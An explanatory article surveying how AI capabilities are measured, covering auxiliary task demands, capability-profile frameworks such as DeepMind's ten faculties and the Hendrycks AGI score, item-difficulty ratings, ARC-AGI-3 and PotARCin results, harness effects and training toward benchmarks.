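The picture tasks understated what models can do, and even the text scores were too low for one model. The researchers counted grids as wrong if they had formatting errors, such as extra brackets or commas. When they accepted these grids, Claude Sonnet 4's score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the same as people's.

Developmental psychologists have argued about similar problems for decades. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand it still exists. Many later researchers think younger infants do understand this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. If so, memory and coordination are auxiliary task demands.

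*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looked for the same effect in 13 downloadable models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, for example, Hu and Frank showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more grammatical. They also checked, without asking a question, which sentence the model rated as more probable. The second method doesn't require the model to understand an instruction or reply with a number.

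They made similar comparisons on three other abilities. For predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model for the word with reading off the model's probabilities. For analogies and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between given ones. One trick question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3 but actually costs $1.50.

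For the three abilities with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the effect of the extra demands as a difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b))

where a is accuracy on the less demanding version and b is accuracy on the more demanding one. If a small model gets 70% and 55%, its gap is 0.65. If a large one gets 90% and 88%, its gap is 0.20. For word prediction, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct word.

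Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap between versions tended to shrink as models got larger. The link with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions. A single model also showed an ability earlier in its training when tested on the less demanding version. A demanding test can therefore make small models look further behind large ones than they are, and make an ability seem to develop later than it does.

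Guessing may explain part of the result for analogies, because a model that understands nothing will sometimes choose the right option but will almost never write the right answer. This objection doesn't apply to word prediction, or to grammar, where guessing scores 50% on both versions. But the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), so word prediction is the strongest evidence. The study also suggests that today's leading models, which are far more capable than any of the 13 it tested, should have little trouble with simple instructions.

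### Unfair conditions and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are too quick to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks a capability. Psychologists who study people are wary of inferring competence from success and incompetence from failure. The two philosophers argue that language model researchers are almost always wary only of inferring competence from success.

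Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got none. Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have taught the models the task, just as the practice may have taught the people.

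A model may also fail because the tester gives it too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks", so its early failure didn't mean it couldn't solve the question.

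Another possible cause is interference within the model from memorised answers. Researchers have trained small networks to do addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network can develop a general method for these sums but still make mistakes on new ones until further training removes the answers it memorised earlier.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's success because its method isn't human. A model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not, because it would fail on sums outside the table. By this standard, Claude's rule for finding the middle colour is flawed because it fails when the colours change places, not because a person would never think of it.

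These arguments could excuse any failure, since a defender can always think of some incidental demand. Millière and Rathkopf describe their claims as empirical, so anyone who blames an incidental demand should have to show that the model does better without it, as Webb and colleagues tried to do for counting in letter puzzles. Researchers made such a check with ConceptARC, where o3's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 77.1% when they presented the tasks as text instead of pictures. Its failures on pictures were therefore poor evidence that it couldn't solve the puzzles, though they were a good reason not to rely on it to solve them from pictures.

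## Measuring a profile of capabilities instead of one score

A single accuracy figure for o3 on ConceptARC's picture puzzles would hide that the model often found the rule and then misread or misdrew the grid. Several research groups propose scoring each capability separately, which would give every model a profile instead of one number. The idea is older than language models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs. It also points out that measuring abilities is difficult because the tester no longer has a clearly defined task.

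### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind designed its framework to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide those abilities into ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
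|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
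| Problem solving | Combining the faculties above to solve problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Combining them to interpret social situations and respond appropriately |

Testers would first assemble many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and its items should stay private. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores. They should also vary in difficulty, because AI systems still fail some tasks that people find easy.

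Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people the system outscores in each faculty. A system that outscored 620 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. Fixing the comparison group in advance avoids the ambiguity of GPT-4's bar exam result, which was at the 90th percentile in one group and below the 50th in another.

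Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. They describe a system above the median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but beating the median in all ten is a harder standard, because few people do it. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would.

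The framework also requires an estimate of the uncertainty in each score. With 1,000 people, the margin of sampling error is only about 3 points for a percentile near the middle. A bigger source of uncertainty is whether the tasks isolate the intended faculty, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it.

The paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one, because many of the necessary tests don't exist. It describes large gaps in the testing of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but many good ones are public and so open to contamination. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests. A test of metacognition might have a model state its confidence in each answer, then check whether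 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

### A total out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already published scores for real models. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities, worth 10 points each, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this classification of human abilities from more than a century of factor analysis, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

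| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could explain algebra well to a pupil but might not remember a week later what the pupil had found hard. The total of 57 doesn't show this difference, nor does it mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of what an educated adult can do.

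The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) stresses that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, whereas in an ordinary average, strength in mathematics makes up for having no memory. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that have an adjustable exponent p:

total = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

where x is the score on each ability as a fraction of full marks. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When p is 0.5, low scores count for more and GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches 0, so does GPT-5's total, because of the zero for storing memories. The same ten results can therefore support any total from 0% to 57%, depending on how far one ability may compensate for another. This is a good reason to publish the profile and treat any total with caution.

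Using equal weights is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of any claim about AI, but that the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines were later decisions that need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe many small tasks instead of providing a fixed dataset, and anyone can check them by hand using the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to train for, but two careful testers could get different scores.

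The two lists of ten also differ in how they treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the marks, as human intelligence tests often do. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it separately, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

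### Putting models and questions on the same scale

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are. A model might get 80% on one reasoning test and 50% on another only because the second is harder. Item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the Rasch model, separates the solver's ability from the item's difficulty. A common version of its formula is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

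where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply success depends on the difference between them. Suppose a is 1. A solver whose ability is one unit below the item's difficulty has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. A solver exactly at the item's level has a probability of 50%, and one who is a unit above it has 73%. If a is 2, the same one-unit differences give 12% and 88%, so the item separates strong solvers from weak ones more clearly.

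Testers usually estimate b from the answers of a group of solvers. This works well for people, whose abilities change slowly, but each new generation of language models can shift the estimates. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate every item directly by the demands it places on the solver. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

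The method rates each test item on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person to complete. A story about Sally's marble might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, so that a multiple-choice question doesn't look harder than it is.

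GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on a level for each. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

To find a model's level on one scale, the researchers take the items that place no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, but it could still miss items below that level and answer items above it. If its curve had a slope of 1, it would get 73% right at level 3.3 and 27% at level 5.3.

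The model answered 62% of those items correctly. Adding many more items at level 5 would push that figure below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same.

The ratings can also explain particular failures. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that one civil service exam, which its users present as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. A low score could therefore have many causes.

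### Predicting success on new tasks

The best argument for these ratings is that they help predict which new items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from an item's ratings. They compared it with a version of Llama they had trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a program that used a numerical summary of the question's words.

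The table gives the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
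| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but predicted results better on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. The estimated probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. A benchmark's overall accuracy can't predict which items a model will get right, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

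The ratings' advantage over the trained Llama was much smaller for o1, the strongest model in the study. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 and the Llama 0.74 for GPT-4o, but for o1 they scored 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. Some models had estimated abilities above 5, where the battery has few items, and current models are far stronger than o1. The researchers propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, to extend the scales without changing older results.

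These predictions are more direct evidence for the item ratings than for the models' ability levels, because the prediction program learned from the ratings and didn't use the levels. They also cover only text questions, so an employer can't assume the method would predict success at a week-long project with unclear instructions.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

François Chollet, the creator of ARC, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns a new skill from limited experience, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) explain in *PotARCin*. He wants to measure this instead of existing skills because a developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by training it on more examples, and that improvement may reveal little about how the system would handle a new task.

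ARC's puzzles limit the experience and prior knowledge a solver can use. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), a puzzle typically has two to four examples and requires only ideas that people may be born with. Chollet left out language to make memorised text less useful. He made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 secret.

The original puzzles test whether a solver finds the rule but not how much experience it needs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures this more directly with 135 handmade games without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, discover the goal and reach it. The score depends on both success and the number of actions.

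For comparison, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. It originally compared AI systems with the second-best person on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing that it would. The human baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. This leaves out anyone who gave up, so the standard is somewhat higher than the average player's performance.

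Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how that spring's models often noticed what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule, or mistook the game for one they knew. Some completed a level without learning how the game worked.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on games that are not public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a similar run at the highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

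These results are strong evidence that the models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly, but weaker evidence about learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. The score counts only the actions in the game, not the computation between moves or any practice on similar games during training. A model trained on thousands of puzzle games might need few actions because it had already learned how such games tend to work. The foundation itself calls the result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

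### How much depends on the software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for the model.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
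|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when two settings let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

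A person playing the games remembers earlier moves without writing them down, so OpenAI's features make the comparison with people fairer. Deciding what to put in the notes is an auxiliary task demand. ARC Prize reasonably defends its standard harness on the grounds that every company's model faces the same conditions and that a future AGI ought to cope with them. It now publishes both results, labelled separately.

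Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how the parts work and customers use them together. They admit that this can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They suggest deciding which tools to allow in each test and giving human test-takers the same ones. That makes the comparison fairer, but a score with search allowed would still be a poor measure of memory for both people and systems.

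### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin, a benchmark from Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can use the same rule in other ways. The name refers to the study of potemkin understanding, in which models correctly defined concepts and then misapplied them. In one ARC puzzle, the position of a grey square in each row determines the colour of the whole row. A solver who has learned that rule should be able to do more than colour one new grid. PotARCin tests five other uses of it:

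| Use | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that carries out the rule |
| Classification | Judge which of five before-and-after pairs follow the rule |
| Generation | Invent a new pair that follows it |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks it |
| Inversion | Work out a possible starting grid from a finished one |

Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles from the first version of ARC, using programs to mark all the answers. The models answered 63% to 89% of puzzles correctly on the ordinary task, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. The ranking of the models also changed. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 by 72.9% to 63.4% on the ordinary task, but Kimi passed all five additional tests on 38.6% of puzzles, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax. On 50 new puzzles the team made, no model passed all five tests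 more than 8% of the time.

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore checked whether five different tests reveal more failures than five repetitions of one test. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had previously passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repetitions of a single test. Without the generation test, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. There is clear evidence that models use these rules unreliably, but only slight evidence that switching between uses causes the failures.

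The paper also reports that models "frequently contradict" rules they have formalised correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer agreed with the program only about a fifth of the time. But a wrong answer should nearly always disagree with a correct program, so this figure adds little information beyond the failure rates. Each test was also a separate conversation in which the model couldn't see the program it had written.

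The study's largest gap is the lack of a human baseline. Team members checked that people could solve the new puzzles in the ordinary way, but nobody measured how often people pass all five additional tests. Most people would fail the first because they can't write Python. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning settings, and newer models may do better. PotARCin is still useful for comparing models because it separates some that have similar ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on the original task, but Gemini passed all five additional tests on 58% of puzzles and Claude on 38%.

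### Whether human faculties are the right categories

Psychologists chose their categories to describe people, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently. A person uses the same brain to remember a long conversation and to think about it, whereas a language model may store the conversation in a separate database. Burnell and colleagues agree that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point and define the faculties by what a system can accomplish, so a database could count as memory if the system could use it to recall information.

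Zhou and colleagues go further in adapting the categories. They draw on research on animals and AI as well as people, and argue that human constructs such as working memory and processing speed reveal little about AI systems. Both are among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, so a fifth of that AGI score comes from categories that Zhou and colleagues would leave out.

Human baselines also bring back the problem of measurement invariance, since a memory task may not measure the same trait in a person and a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes this as an open question that the theory's long record with people can't answer. Giving both groups the same instructions and tools, as DeepMind recommends, removes some unfair differences but doesn't show that the tasks measure the same trait in both. A percentile is still a meaningful comparison of results on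 the same tasks, but it's doubtful whether a system at the 90th percentile for social cognition would handle an upset customer as well as a person with the same score.

Demand ratings don't use human percentiles, though people wrote the level descriptions and checked a sample of the ratings. The best evidence for the categories is that the ratings predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. DeepMind's framework doesn't yet have such evidence. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that plans badly will struggle with long jobs, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They also say that testing faculties can't replace testing systems on the actual work, and they mention GDPval as a closer test of it.

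### When developers aim at the test

Any test that companies take seriously gives them a reason to train for it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the ARC Prize competition around a freely available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, but it does not show that the smaller model is more intelligent. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training. The system was not trained on the test games, so it had to work out their rules, but its score partly reflects how well people had prepared it for this kind of game.

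The ARC Prize Foundation tries to keep such preparation out of its main rankings by focusing on general-purpose systems and discounting gains from work aimed at the benchmark. It also has to keep replacing its tests with new kinds as models master them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months. These replacements make it hard to compare results from one test with results from the next.

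A private test of ten faculties in many formats would be harder to train for than one public benchmark. A company could still train its model on similar tasks for each faculty, or learn from its scores if it took the test repeatedly. This training might also produce real improvement. If a model's memory score rose after thousands of memory exercises, testers could check the gain by giving the model a month-long project and seeing whether it still remembered the client's instructions at the end.
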